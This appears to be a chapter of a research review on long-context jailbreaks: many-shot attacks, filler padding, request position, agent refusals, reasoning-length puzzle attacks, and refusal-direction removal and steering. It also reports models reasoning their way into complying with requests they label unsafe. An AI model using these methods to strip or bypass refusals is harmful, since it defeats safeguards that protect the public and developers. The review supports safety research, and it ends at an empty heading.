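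Suppose a personality test asks a yes-or-no question, and safety training has made "yes" very unlikely. With the invented values C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Examples | −ln P | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

Every fourfold increase in the number of examples halves −ln P. If more safety training doubled C to 20, an attacker would need four times as many examples to reach any given probability. If the training halved α to 0.25 instead, reaching 54% would take about 65,000 examples. If it raised K to 1, the probability could never exceed 37%.

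In the experiments by Anil and colleagues, safety training mostly raised C and left α about the same. This fits the Bayesian argument that such training delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

The formula is harder to interpret for long replies because it tracks the probability of one exact text. Any particular reply of several hundred words has a tiny probability, even when the model is certain to comply, because the model could word its answer in many other ways. A steady improvement on the curve therefore can't be converted directly into a success rate.

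Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when a model learned harmless tasks from examples, such as logic problems and trivia questions. They take this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on ordinary learning from context. If so, developers may find it hard to remove the weakness without harming this useful ability.

The researchers also worked out why a power law might arise. In their simplified model, one attention head spreads its attention equally over the n examples and passes on the average of what it reads from them. As n grows, random differences between examples cancel out and the average settles. The expected chance of a harmful reply then approaches its limit as

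expected chance ≈ limit + constant / n

The distance to the limit halves each time the number of examples doubles, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The simplified model does not explain why, in the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and so learned faster from the examples. That pattern may not be general, because a formula with the same exponent for every model size fitted the results well on two sets of harmless questions.

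### Later tests of many-shot jailbreaking

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found the same power law on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 examples. Panickssery had also worked on the original study, so the replication was not fully independent. The pair also flattened the slope by fine-tuning the model, which Anil and colleagues had not achieved.

In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) measured success rates on newer open models. They gave each AdvBench request three tries, with a fresh selection of examples each time, and used a safety model from Meta as the judge. The table shows the results for four of the models.

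| Model | No examples | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 3.1% | 31.9% | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 8.9% | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 1.4% | 34.2% | 32.1% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| OpenChat 3.6 8B | 25.2% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 50.8% | Too long |

The attack worked on all four models, but adding examples mostly stopped helping by 64, and by eight on GLM-4. Extrapolating from the early gains would have produced far too high a forecast. Llama 3.1 8B was vulnerable even though its developers had trained it specifically against long-context attacks.

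Ma and colleagues then changed the wording of the examples and the mix of topics, keeping the number of examples fixed. With 64 examples, the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 45% to 74%. The changes added little text, so the result is further evidence that content matters.

Many-shot prompts can also speed up attacks that rely on repeated attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* describes an attack that tries many variations of a request until one succeeds. Adding many-shot examples let the attack reach the same success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28 times faster.

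### Harmful content or sheer length?

Adding examples also lengthens the prompt, so a rising success rate could come from the examples or from the length. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared harmful examples with other text of the same length on Llama and Qwen models, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

The experiment used 50 harmful requests that models refused when asked plainly. Each prompt opened with an instruction, continued with filler and ended with the request. The filler was harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, meaningless ones, essays by the investor Paul Graham, or "lorem ipsum", imitation Latin used as placeholder text. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table shows approximate success rates on Llama 3.1 70B, which complied with about 3% of the requests without filler.

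| Filler | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 4% | 2% | 4% | 85% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 90% | 45% | 1% | 33% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 61% | 47% | 0% | 76% |
| Essays | 21% | 91% | 47% | 15% |
| Lorem ipsum | 47% | 56% | 28% | 95% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the main factor and that the content of the filler matters much less. The table supports part of this, since an attack that works with imitation Latin as filler doesn't need examples of harmful compliance. But at 8,000 tokens, success ranged from 2% to 91% depending on the filler, so content mattered a great deal. The simple dilution theory predicts that success rises steadily with length, but most of these rates rose, fell and sometimes rose again.

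The best evidence that context length matters comes from a test that packed different numbers of harmful examples into the same space. On Qwen2.5 7B, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests with 128 long examples filling 128,000 tokens. With 128 shorter examples, filling about 32,000 tokens, it succeeded on 4%. But the large increase came only at the longest setting, close to the limit of the model's context window, so it may reflect a breakdown near that limit instead of a gradual weakening of refusals. The judge's instructions also focused on whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a confused but agreeable reply might have counted as a success.

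Every filler comparison opened with a jailbreak instruction that gave the model a role in which its usual restrictions supposedly did not apply. The comparisons therefore show that harmless text can strengthen a jailbreak, but not that it can defeat a refusal by itself. Kim and colleagues also tested harmful examples after an ordinary instruction to be helpful. With up to 256 examples, the success rate never exceeded 10% on any of six models. With 512, it reached 92% on Qwen2.5 7B, 78% on Llama 3.1 70B and 22% on Qwen2.5 14B, but no more than about 4% on the other three.

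One of those three was Llama 3.1 8B, which never gave a harmful reply at any number of examples from one to 512. Ma and colleagues had got harmful replies from the same model on 45% of requests with only 64 examples. They tried each request three times, but that can't account for the difference, because a 45% success rate over three independent tries implies an average of at least 18% per try. Easier requests are also an unlikely explanation, since the model complied with only 0.6% of theirs when they added no examples.

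The source of the examples is a more plausible reason. Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets, while Ma and colleagues, like Anil and colleagues, had models write new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the attack may depend on harmful material that is new to the target model. If developers had used the public examples in safety training, a prompt full of them might even make a model more likely to refuse.

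A test of Llama 3.1 8B before post-training supports the same conclusion. Harmful examples raised the attack success rate and harmless ones did not, as the learning theory predicts. Post-training made the model more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. The content of the examples seems to matter in both versions, but safety training can reverse its effect.

Kim and colleagues also found that harmful replies became steadily more probable on Llama 3.1 8B as they added examples, while the success rate stayed near zero. This is consistent with the power law. In the invented example above, going from one to four examples makes "yes" about 150 times more likely, but its probability is still below 1%. A model that always picks the most probable token, as in Kim and colleagues' tests, would still answer "no".

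### Harmless text after a request

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, tested harmless text without a jailbreak instruction. They placed each of 80 HarmBench requests at the start of a prompt and followed it with textbook-style passages on the same general subject that did not contain the answer. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the passages for all the targets.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues also ran many-shot jailbreaking on the same four models.

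| Model | Plain request | Harmful examples | Harmless passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 45.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.0% | 12.5% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.0% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

Which kind of added text worked better depended on the model. Harmless passages more than doubled the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B but had little effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where about five more requests out of 80 succeeded. Harmful examples worked best on Gemini, but on Mistral they cut the success rate to less than a quarter of what the plain request achieved.

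The results on Llama and Qwen are hard to explain by shallow safety training alone, because the padding lengthened only the prompt and did not delay the answer.

Shah and colleagues measured refusals separately from harmful help. They used a keyword rule to calculate the non-refusal rate and a trained classifier to calculate the attack success rate, which counts only replies judged to have carried out the harmful request. The non-refusal rate was consistently higher than the attack success rate.

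Longer passages made Mistral refuse less often but slightly lowered the attack success rate, apparently because the model was losing its ability to answer along with its tendency to refuse. Shah and colleagues conclude that Llama's safety weakened faster than its ability, as the dilution theory requires. However, they infer this from the refusal and attack success rates on harmful requests. Testing the model on harmless questions of similar difficulty, placed in the same passages, would have measured its ability more directly.

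### Position and relevance

The position of the request made a large difference. Shah and colleagues moved it from the beginning to the end of 20,000-token prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, both the non-refusal rate and the success rate fell steadily the later the request appeared.

On Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate and the refusal rate were both lowest when the request was between a quarter and halfway through the text. The model seems to have missed the request there, so it neither refused nor helped. When the request was at the end, the model detected it and refused more often. The request was most dangerous at the beginning, because the model could still detect it but was less likely to refuse than at the end.

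The researchers found a similar effect in an agent that used GPT-4o to operate a web browser. When they moved the harmful goal from the end of the prompt to the beginning and changed nothing else, the direct request and several established attacks succeeded more often. They suggest that interfaces for long documents should put the user's request last.

They offer two possible reasons. First, a model may give more weight to nearby text when it generates a reply, so a request thousands of tokens back has less influence. Second, in safety training the refusal usually comes right after the harmful request, so a request followed by pages of harmless text is unfamiliar. The first is a form of dilution and the second is mismatched generalisation, and moving the request changes both at once.

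Padding and the overload attacks probably rely on at least partly different weaknesses. Upadhayay and colleagues put their extra tasks before the harmful question, where padding was least effective in the tests by Shah and colleagues.

On Llama 3.1 8B, passages related to the request raised attack success much more than random web-page code of the same length. Shah and colleagues propose that a model mostly ignores irrelevant text but attends to relevant text, which leaves less attention for the request. In the attention formula, relevant passages would reduce the request's score advantage. Shah and colleagues did not report attention measurements to test this.

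A simpler explanation is that textbook passages on the same subject may make a request look educational, much as a believable context helped the attacks in Franco's tests. The passages might also help a small model write a better answer. The irrelevant text was code, so the comparison changed the form of the text as well as its relevance. Textbook passages on an unrelated subject would have been a better control.

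Irrelevant text can make attacks more successful under other conditions. Kim and colleagues added essays unrelated to the requests, which raised the success rate on the same Llama model from about 2% to as much as 44%. But their prompts also included a jailbreak instruction and put the request last. Harmless text may need to be relevant only when nothing else in the prompt encourages the model to comply.

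### A few long prompts or many short ones

Processing a long prompt costs more, so an attacker could spend the same amount on many plain requests. Shah and colleagues compared these options by fixing a budget of B tokens. If the request takes about 100 tokens and the padding takes L, the number of tries is

N = B / (100 + L)

They estimated each request's success rate from 100 runs and applied the formula for repeated tries. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best padding length was about 1,000 tokens. With 50,000, it was about 10,000, which allows only about five tries, compared with 500 for requests without padding. The calculation left out the effort of writing the passages, which an attacker can reuse.

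This comparison is fairer than those in most attack studies, but it probably underestimates how often the plain request would succeed. If a request succeeds once in 500 tries on average, it has an 82% chance of failing in all 100 runs, and the calculation then puts its success rate at zero. Yet 500 tries would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. To settle the matter, researchers would have to send the plain requests as many times as the budget allows.

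### Agents with long contexts

An agent's context grows long in ordinary use because each step adds actions and tool outputs. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless counterparts for agents with simulated tools. They used up to 200,000 tokens of padding for most models, and up to 800,000 in one test. They note that LongSafety, an earlier long-context benchmark, uses inputs of about 5,000 tokens.

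The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool, so that failures would mostly come from the padding. They scored how much of each task an agent completed and had a model judge whether the agent refused. In their main tests, they placed random tokens after the task.

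| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance as padding grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell by half on harmless tasks and by two-thirds on harmful ones |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the context limit | Fell by about 10 percentage points on harmless tasks |
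| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Fell slightly on harmful tasks from a low starting point |

The paper reports Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10% in the abstract but about 40%, half its original level, in the results section. With either figure, the drop in refusals did not make the agent more useful to an attacker, because at that length it could hardly complete any task. Its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero, even though the model officially accepts two million tokens.

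GPT-4.1-nano's rising refusal rate is not clear evidence of greater caution either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Pages of random tokens might confuse a model into declining, and the judge could count that as a refusal. At 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than at 200,000 but performed even worse.

The researchers accessed three of the models through a service that may add its own safety filters, so those filters may have caused some of the changes. They tested GPT-5 on harmless tasks only up to 10,000 tokens of padding, so its steady refusals at greater lengths don't show how well it could still do those tasks.

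GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks most often when the padding was fiction, followed by Wikipedia articles, random tokens and finally other task descriptions. Relevant text therefore had no advantage over unrelated text here, unlike in the tests by Shah and colleagues.

A few agents refused only after they had begun to use their tools. Longer contexts increased the proportion of these delayed refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that searches for private information and then declines to publish it may already have done some harm, even though the agent would count as safe in a refusal rate.

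### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from combining two effects of long contexts. The rate of harmful success is a product:

harmful success = share not refused × share of those carried out

An agent that refused 80% of harmful tasks and completed 90% of the rest would have a harmful success rate of 18%. If padding lowered its refusal rate to 40% and its completion rate on the tasks it attempted to 30%, the harmful success rate would still be 18%, even though the agent had become much less safe and much less capable.

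The two studies of padding seem to disagree about position, but the difference between written answers and agent tasks can explain this. Shah and colleagues got more harmful answers when the request came before the padding. Hadeliya and colleagues tested agents using GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, and found that performance on harmful tasks fell more when the task came before the padding than when it came after. A written answer takes one reply, whereas an agent has to keep returning to its instructions over many steps. Text that separates a model from its instructions may weaken refusals in both settings but do more damage to the agent's ability to finish the task.

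The amount of padding also differed. Shah and colleagues tested positions at 20,000 tokens, while the worst losses of ability in the agent tests came at around 100,000 or more. The most dangerous length may be a moderate one, long enough to weaken refusals but short enough that the model still works well. The evidence from Llama 3.1 70B is mixed. With essays as filler, its rates peaked at about 8,000 tokens, which fits this idea, but its high rates with other fillers at 128,000 tokens do not.

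The agent results also don't fit the overload theory well. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast both lost much of their ability on harmless tasks, the usual sign of overload, but GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok 4 Fast less often. A loss of ability therefore doesn't reliably predict a loss of safety. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals don't fit the simple dilution theory well either, unless they came from confusion.

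Learning from examples has better support, because it explains why the topics and wording of harmful examples matter and why the same curve appears on harmless tasks. But it can't explain why lorem ipsum strengthens a jailbreak or why textbook passages weaken refusals. Long prompts probably exploit several weaknesses, whose importance varies with a model's training. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, date from 2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.

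## Long reasoning and what happens inside the model

Researchers have reported that reasoning can make a model's refusals either less or more reliable. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so a harmful request can be far back in its context by the time the reply begins. If a longer context weakens refusals, reasoning should weaken them too. But the model can also use its reasoning to check the request against the rules it learned in training, which should help it refuse more reliably.

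### More time to apply the rules

The best-known evidence that reasoning helps comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models while varying how much the models reasoned. They did not train the models to resist these attacks.

Most of their tests had a clear right answer. In one, the model was told to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker filled that passage with text meant to produce a wrong answer, such as 42 or one more than the correct result. Some attacks used many examples of wrong answers, and in others an attacker model revised its text up to 25 times. As the model reasoned more, the attacks' success rate generally fell, often to about zero. The same happened when the researchers hid instructions in web pages that the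 model had to read.

A few attacks worked better when the model reasoned a little than when it barely reasoned at all. One was meant to make the model multiply the correct answer by seven, and the researchers think a model that barely reasoned could not follow the attacker's pattern.

The results for harmful requests were mixed. When the researchers combined 60 such requests with 35 known jailbreaks, robustness rose almost steadily with more reasoning. But when an attacker model could rephrase the requests freely, it succeeded within a few tries however much the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. For example, when a model was asked how people had plagiarised in the past, it described copying and uncredited paraphrasing, and the grader counted the answer as harmful help. They compare the model to a judge in court, who can apply a clear law better with more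 time but can't fix a vague one.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
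| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The middle three levels hardly differed, and the averages are rough because each level had only 20 successes. But the testers adapted to the model as they went, which makes this a harder test than a fixed set of prompts.

Reasoning also gave attackers a new target. A "think less" attack shortened the reasoning of o1-mini and made other attacks on it more effective, though it worked less well on o1-preview. The researchers also saw models get stuck in long, unproductive reasoning, which they call "nerd sniping". At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length.

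That last finding is compatible with the main one. The researchers set the level of reasoning, but the length of the model's reasoning still varied from prompt to prompt, and a confusing prompt could cause both a long trace and a mistake. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to vary it directly while keeping the prompt the same.

### Replies from tests on open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, did this with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model reached its budget, they cut off its reasoning and made it answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

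More reasoning helped models resist prompt injection. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the injected instructions with the smallest reasoning budget and about 75% with the largest. Its prompts told it to ignore such instructions, so it had a clear rule to apply. More reasoning hardly changed how often models refused plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

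These results count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues looked for harmful material in the trace itself, robustness on harmful requests dropped by 20 to 40 percentage points as the budget grew. They explain this by applying the formula for repeated tries to tokens. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a trace of 100 tokens has about a 1% chance of containing at least one harmful token, and a trace of 16,000 has about an 80% chance. The decline therefore follows partly from how robustness is defined, since a longer text has more places for something harmful to appear. It is still dangerous if users can read the trace, because they can take harmful details from it even when the final answer is a refusal. Hiding the trace helps, but testers in a public competition still extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than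 8,000 attempts.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers another reply, proposing that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble something in the model's training. Models that are already robust would then gain the most. This could explain why extra reasoning helped OpenAI's models so much when the rules were clear. The proposal would also mean that extra reasoning alone can't make a weakly trained model safe.

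### Puzzles before a harmful request

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that long reasoning weakens refusal. "Chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace. In a pilot study, they gave s1-32B, an open reasoning model, 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The model complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% with its natural reasoning, and 80% when the prompt called for much longer reasoning.

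They then built an attack that makes the model solve many harmless puzzles before it reaches a harmful request. The reasoning often took more than five minutes. The table compares the attack's success on 100 HarmBench requests with that of the best of three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models.

| Model | Best earlier attack | Puzzle attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
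| Grok 3 Mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 94% |

The attack also succeeded on every request to four other models, including DeepSeek-R1, so it clearly worked on leading models of 2025. It is much less clear whether the length of the reasoning made it work.

The prompts also disguised the request as part of the puzzle. A program revised them using the target model's earlier replies, so the attack had several chances to find a disguise that worked. The experiment did not test the same disguise with a short puzzle, or a long puzzle followed by a plainly worded request.

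The results for GPT-5-mini suggest that the disguise matters a lot. Zhao and colleagues attacked the model with 50 requests at each of three settings of reasoning effort. The attack succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort, so there is no steady trend. If the attack needed long reasoning, it should have done much worse at minimal effort. However, the researchers point out that the effort setting is not the same as the visible length of the reasoning, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of length.

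*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) separates the two factors, although it varies prompt length rather than reasoning length. The harmful request appeared word for word in one condition, while in the other the model had to piece it together from fragments. The table gives the average share of safe responses.

| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
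|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Pieced together | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Splitting up the request caused a drop of 45 percentage points before the researchers added any text. Adding 64,000 tokens caused a drop of 5 points when the request was plain and 13 points when it was disguised. Length may therefore have little effect on its own but make a disguise more effective.

The pilot study on s1-32B used no puzzles, so it avoids the problem of disguise. But the condition with the longest reasoning also changed the prompt, and asking for long step-by-step work may itself encourage a fuller answer. The rise from 27% to 51% doesn't have this flaw. It conflicts with the flat refusal rates that Wu and colleagues measured on 12 models, possibly because s1-32B had weaker safety training than some of them. On present evidence, longer reasoning makes some models, but not all, comply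 more often with plain requests.

### How researchers find the refusal direction

Zhao and colleagues propose that the puzzles cause refusal dilution, a gradual weakening of an internal signal for refusing. To test this, they needed to measure the signal.

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer uses these numbers to compute an update and adds it to them, and the final list determines the probabilities of the next token. We can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the difference between two points gives a direction in that space. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controlled refusal in non-reasoning chat models.

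Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, give a clear account of the calculation. They took 100 harmful instructions that a model refused and 100 harmless ones. For each instruction they recorded the activations (the numbers in the residual stream) at one layer and one token position, such as the end of the instruction. They averaged each group and subtracted:

r = average activation for harmful instructions − average activation for harmless instructions

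The result, r, is the refusal direction. Let r̂ be the same direction scaled to a length of one. The strength of the refusal signal in a new activation h is then

R = h · r̂

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. To remove the signal, researchers replace h with h − R × r̂. To add it, they replace h with h + α × r, where α sets how strongly they push.

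In an invented model whose residual stream has only two numbers, the average activation might be (3, 5) for harmful instructions and (3, 1) for harmless ones. The direction r is then (0, 4), and r̂ is (0, 1). A new request with the activation (2, 4.5) has a refusal signal of 4.5, and removing the signal leaves (2, 0). Adding r to the harmless average gives (3, 5), the harmful average. If r controls refusal, adding it should make the model decline a harmless request.

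Zhao and colleagues tried removing and adding the direction in Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers. They tested different layers and positions and chose the combination where removing the direction reduced refusals most. Removing it raised compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%. Changing the direction changes what the model does, so the direction is more than a by-product of refusing.

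The direction could still partly represent the model's recognition of harm, because the harmful instructions differed from the harmless ones in subject as well as in how the model responded to them.

### The signal during a long puzzle

Zhao and colleagues then measured how the signal changed with the length of the reasoning. They put the same puzzle before harmful, disguised harmful and harmless requests, and cut the model's puzzle reasoning to six lengths between about 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. This design is much better than the attack for studying the effect of length, because each request stayed the same while the reasoning grew.

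The signal was close to zero in the first 15 or so layers at every reasoning length. In later layers, it weakened as the reasoning got longer for both kinds of harmful request but changed little for harmless ones. The researchers saw a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

This is the most direct evidence for refusal dilution. The signal stayed stable for harmless requests, which suggests that long reasoning does not distort every activation. But this is only a partial control, because those requests had less of the signal to lose. The extra text was also all puzzle-solving, so the signal may have weakened because of the change of subject rather than the length. Measuring it with an equally long trace about the request itself would help show which was responsible.

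Zhao and colleagues suggest that attention is the link between long reasoning and the weaker signal. They calculated

attention ratio = attention to the harmful request / attention to the puzzle in the prompt

from the last token, for reasoning of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. The ratio fell as the reasoning grew, mostly in layers 15 to 35.

The dilution the researchers describe must involve a shift in attention scores towards the puzzle, because more tokens sharing a fixed total would not by themselves lower the ratio of attention on the request to attention on the puzzle. Suppose the request gets 2% of the attention and the puzzle gets 8%, a ratio of 0.25. If extra tokens take half of the attention from both, the shares become 1% and 4%, and the ratio is still 0.25. The scores could shift because the model is in the middle of solving the puzzle, or because the distance to both passages has changed.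 Either way, the finding is closer to distraction by the puzzle than to an effect of length as such.

### Switching off attention heads

Each layer divides its attention among several "heads", which have separate weights and can respond to different features of the text. Zhao and colleagues picked out 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew. Switching off six of these heads weakened the refusal signal more than switching off six random ones. Heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than the selected heads in later layers.

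The experiment shows that these heads help produce the refusal signal, but not that long reasoning weakens the signal by affecting these heads. To test this, researchers would have to restore the heads' attention to the request during a long puzzle and see whether the refusals come back. The experiment also measured the signal rather than the model's answers.

Other attention heads make refusal less likely. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and then dropped suddenly at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker ends the reasoning. Better aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

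Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. Two of the models with this problem gave harmful answers to about a third of JailbreakBench requests. Switching off 3% of the heads brought harmful output below 10%. The researchers acknowledge that disabling parts of a model can damage its other abilities, and that models can partly compensate for the missing parts.

A sudden drop at the end is not what we would expect from gradual dilution, but the two studies used different prompts, so both effects could exist. The models tested by Yin and colleagues mostly reasoned about the harmful request itself, which keeps the request present in their reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues filled the trace with a puzzle.

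### Recognising harm and acting on it

The findings also depend on what a measure of "refusal" captures. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two of the same small models as Yin and colleagues, both trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Yin and colleagues had found the drop in refusal at the end of the reasoning trace, but this study found that the refusal signal fell sharply at the first token, compared with related models that do not reason. Starting the trace with a single word about safety reduced attack success from 49% to 20% on one model and from 37% to 4% on the other.

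The two studies measured different things. Yin and colleagues used a classifier trained on the last layer, while *First Token Matters* averaged a signal over all layers, using directions taken from the related models. Still, if two reasonable measures put the main drop at opposite ends of the trace, a curve of "the refusal signal" over time needs careful interpretation.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for this by separating the recognition of harm from the computation that produces a refusal. After attention, each transformer layer has a second part, called the MLP, which processes each token on its own. In 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, information about harm was easier to read from the attention parts than from the MLPs, and was already there before post-training. In all 18 pairs, post-training strengthened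 the MLPs' tendency to make refusal words more likely after a harmful request.

The researchers then sampled six Qwen reasoning models at several points in their reasoning traces. The models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests at every point, though less clearly in the middle of the reasoning. The push towards refusal was weak a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, then rose sharply at the start of the answer. At that point it was about as strong with reasoning switched off (median score 13.9) as with reasoning on (16.8).

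In these models, then, a weak refusal signal in the middle of the reasoning is normal and does not mean that the model will comply. If a long puzzle weakens refusals, it must do so by changing what happens when the answer begins. Weng and colleagues did not test puzzle attacks, so their results don't show whether the jump gets smaller after such an attack.

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) bears more directly on the overload theory. Its models pass each token through the same layers several times, so researchers can reduce the computation without changing the prompt. With two loops, one model kept all of its ability to detect harm, but the gap between its refusals of harmful and harmless requests shrank to 78% of its full value. This fits the idea that refusing takes more computation than noticing harm. For the overload theory to hold,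 refusals must also fail before ordinary abilities do. With a single loop, that happened in only one of three models, and many of the answers were too garbled to count. In an ordinary transformer, an extra task doesn't take computation away from later tokens, so the experiment shows what a shortage of computation would do, but not that a prompt can cause one.

### The reasoning text carries part of the decision

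Whether a chat model without reasoning refuses is largely determined at the first token of its reply, where shallow safety training has most of its effect. In a reasoning model, this could be determined before, during or after the reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) looked for this point in four open models.

They gave each model 1,946 prompts, many of them borderline. For each prompt they generated five reasoning traces, and for each trace five answers. A judge scored the answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the prompt alone determined the score, the choice of trace wouldn't affect it. Suppose instead that one trace always leads to a score of 0 and another to a score of 1. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, would be 0.5 across all the answers but zero among answers that share a trace.

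Fixing the trace reduced the spread in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined the result.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then cut traces after each sentence and had the model finish them again, using prompts where the outcome depended on the trace. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. On one harmful request, the model nearly always refused after openings that noted someone was asking for harmful help, and nearly always complied after two openings that took up the question as its own. The same openings had broadly similar effects in another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In GPT-OSS-20B, which its developer had trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was settled more gradually.

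In these tests, removing the refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models without reasoning. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original level. The jump from 11% to 91% on Qwen3-14B therefore doesn't generalize to every reasoning model.

Yang, Meier and colleagues separated the two influences on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused, pushed its activations away from the refusal direction (a technique called steering), and varied how they treated the reasoning text. The table shows the results at the best layer.

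| Steering | Reasoning text | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Towards compliance | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Towards compliance | Removed | 70% |
| Towards compliance | Written again under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

With a direction measured at the end of the reasoning instead of the end of the instruction, compliance with the original text was 43%.

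The original reasoning text limited the effect of steering, which reversed 39 refusals with that text in place and 70 without it. In the last row, replacing the text without steering the activations reversed 48 refusals. The written reasoning therefore has its own effect, but the full effect requires both steering and changing the text. The experiment covers one model with 8 billion parameters, and the judge model agreed with human labels on only 86% of the answers checked, but the differences are large enough to remain despite some judging errors.

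A model's own reasoning can also lead it to comply with requests it labels unsafe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that were trained further on harmless reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and programming. After this training, attack success on a set of harmful requests rose from under 5% to between 60% and 95%, although the models still labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe when asked directly. In a large share of the successful cases, the models had produced justifications for complying during their reasoning.

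These findings suggest a simpler explanation for the puzzle attack. If the reasoning text normally supports a refusal, a trace full of puzzle-solving removes that support because it never addresses whether the request is harmful. Under this explanation, a trace of 2,000 tokens could do as much damage as one of 40,000, whereas gradual dilution predicts that the longer trace does more.

Researchers could test this by ending a long puzzle trace with one sentence that identifies the request as harmful. If refusals returned, that would mean the missing content matters more than the length. If they did not, the case for dilution would be much stronger.

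### Attacks that only waste reasoning

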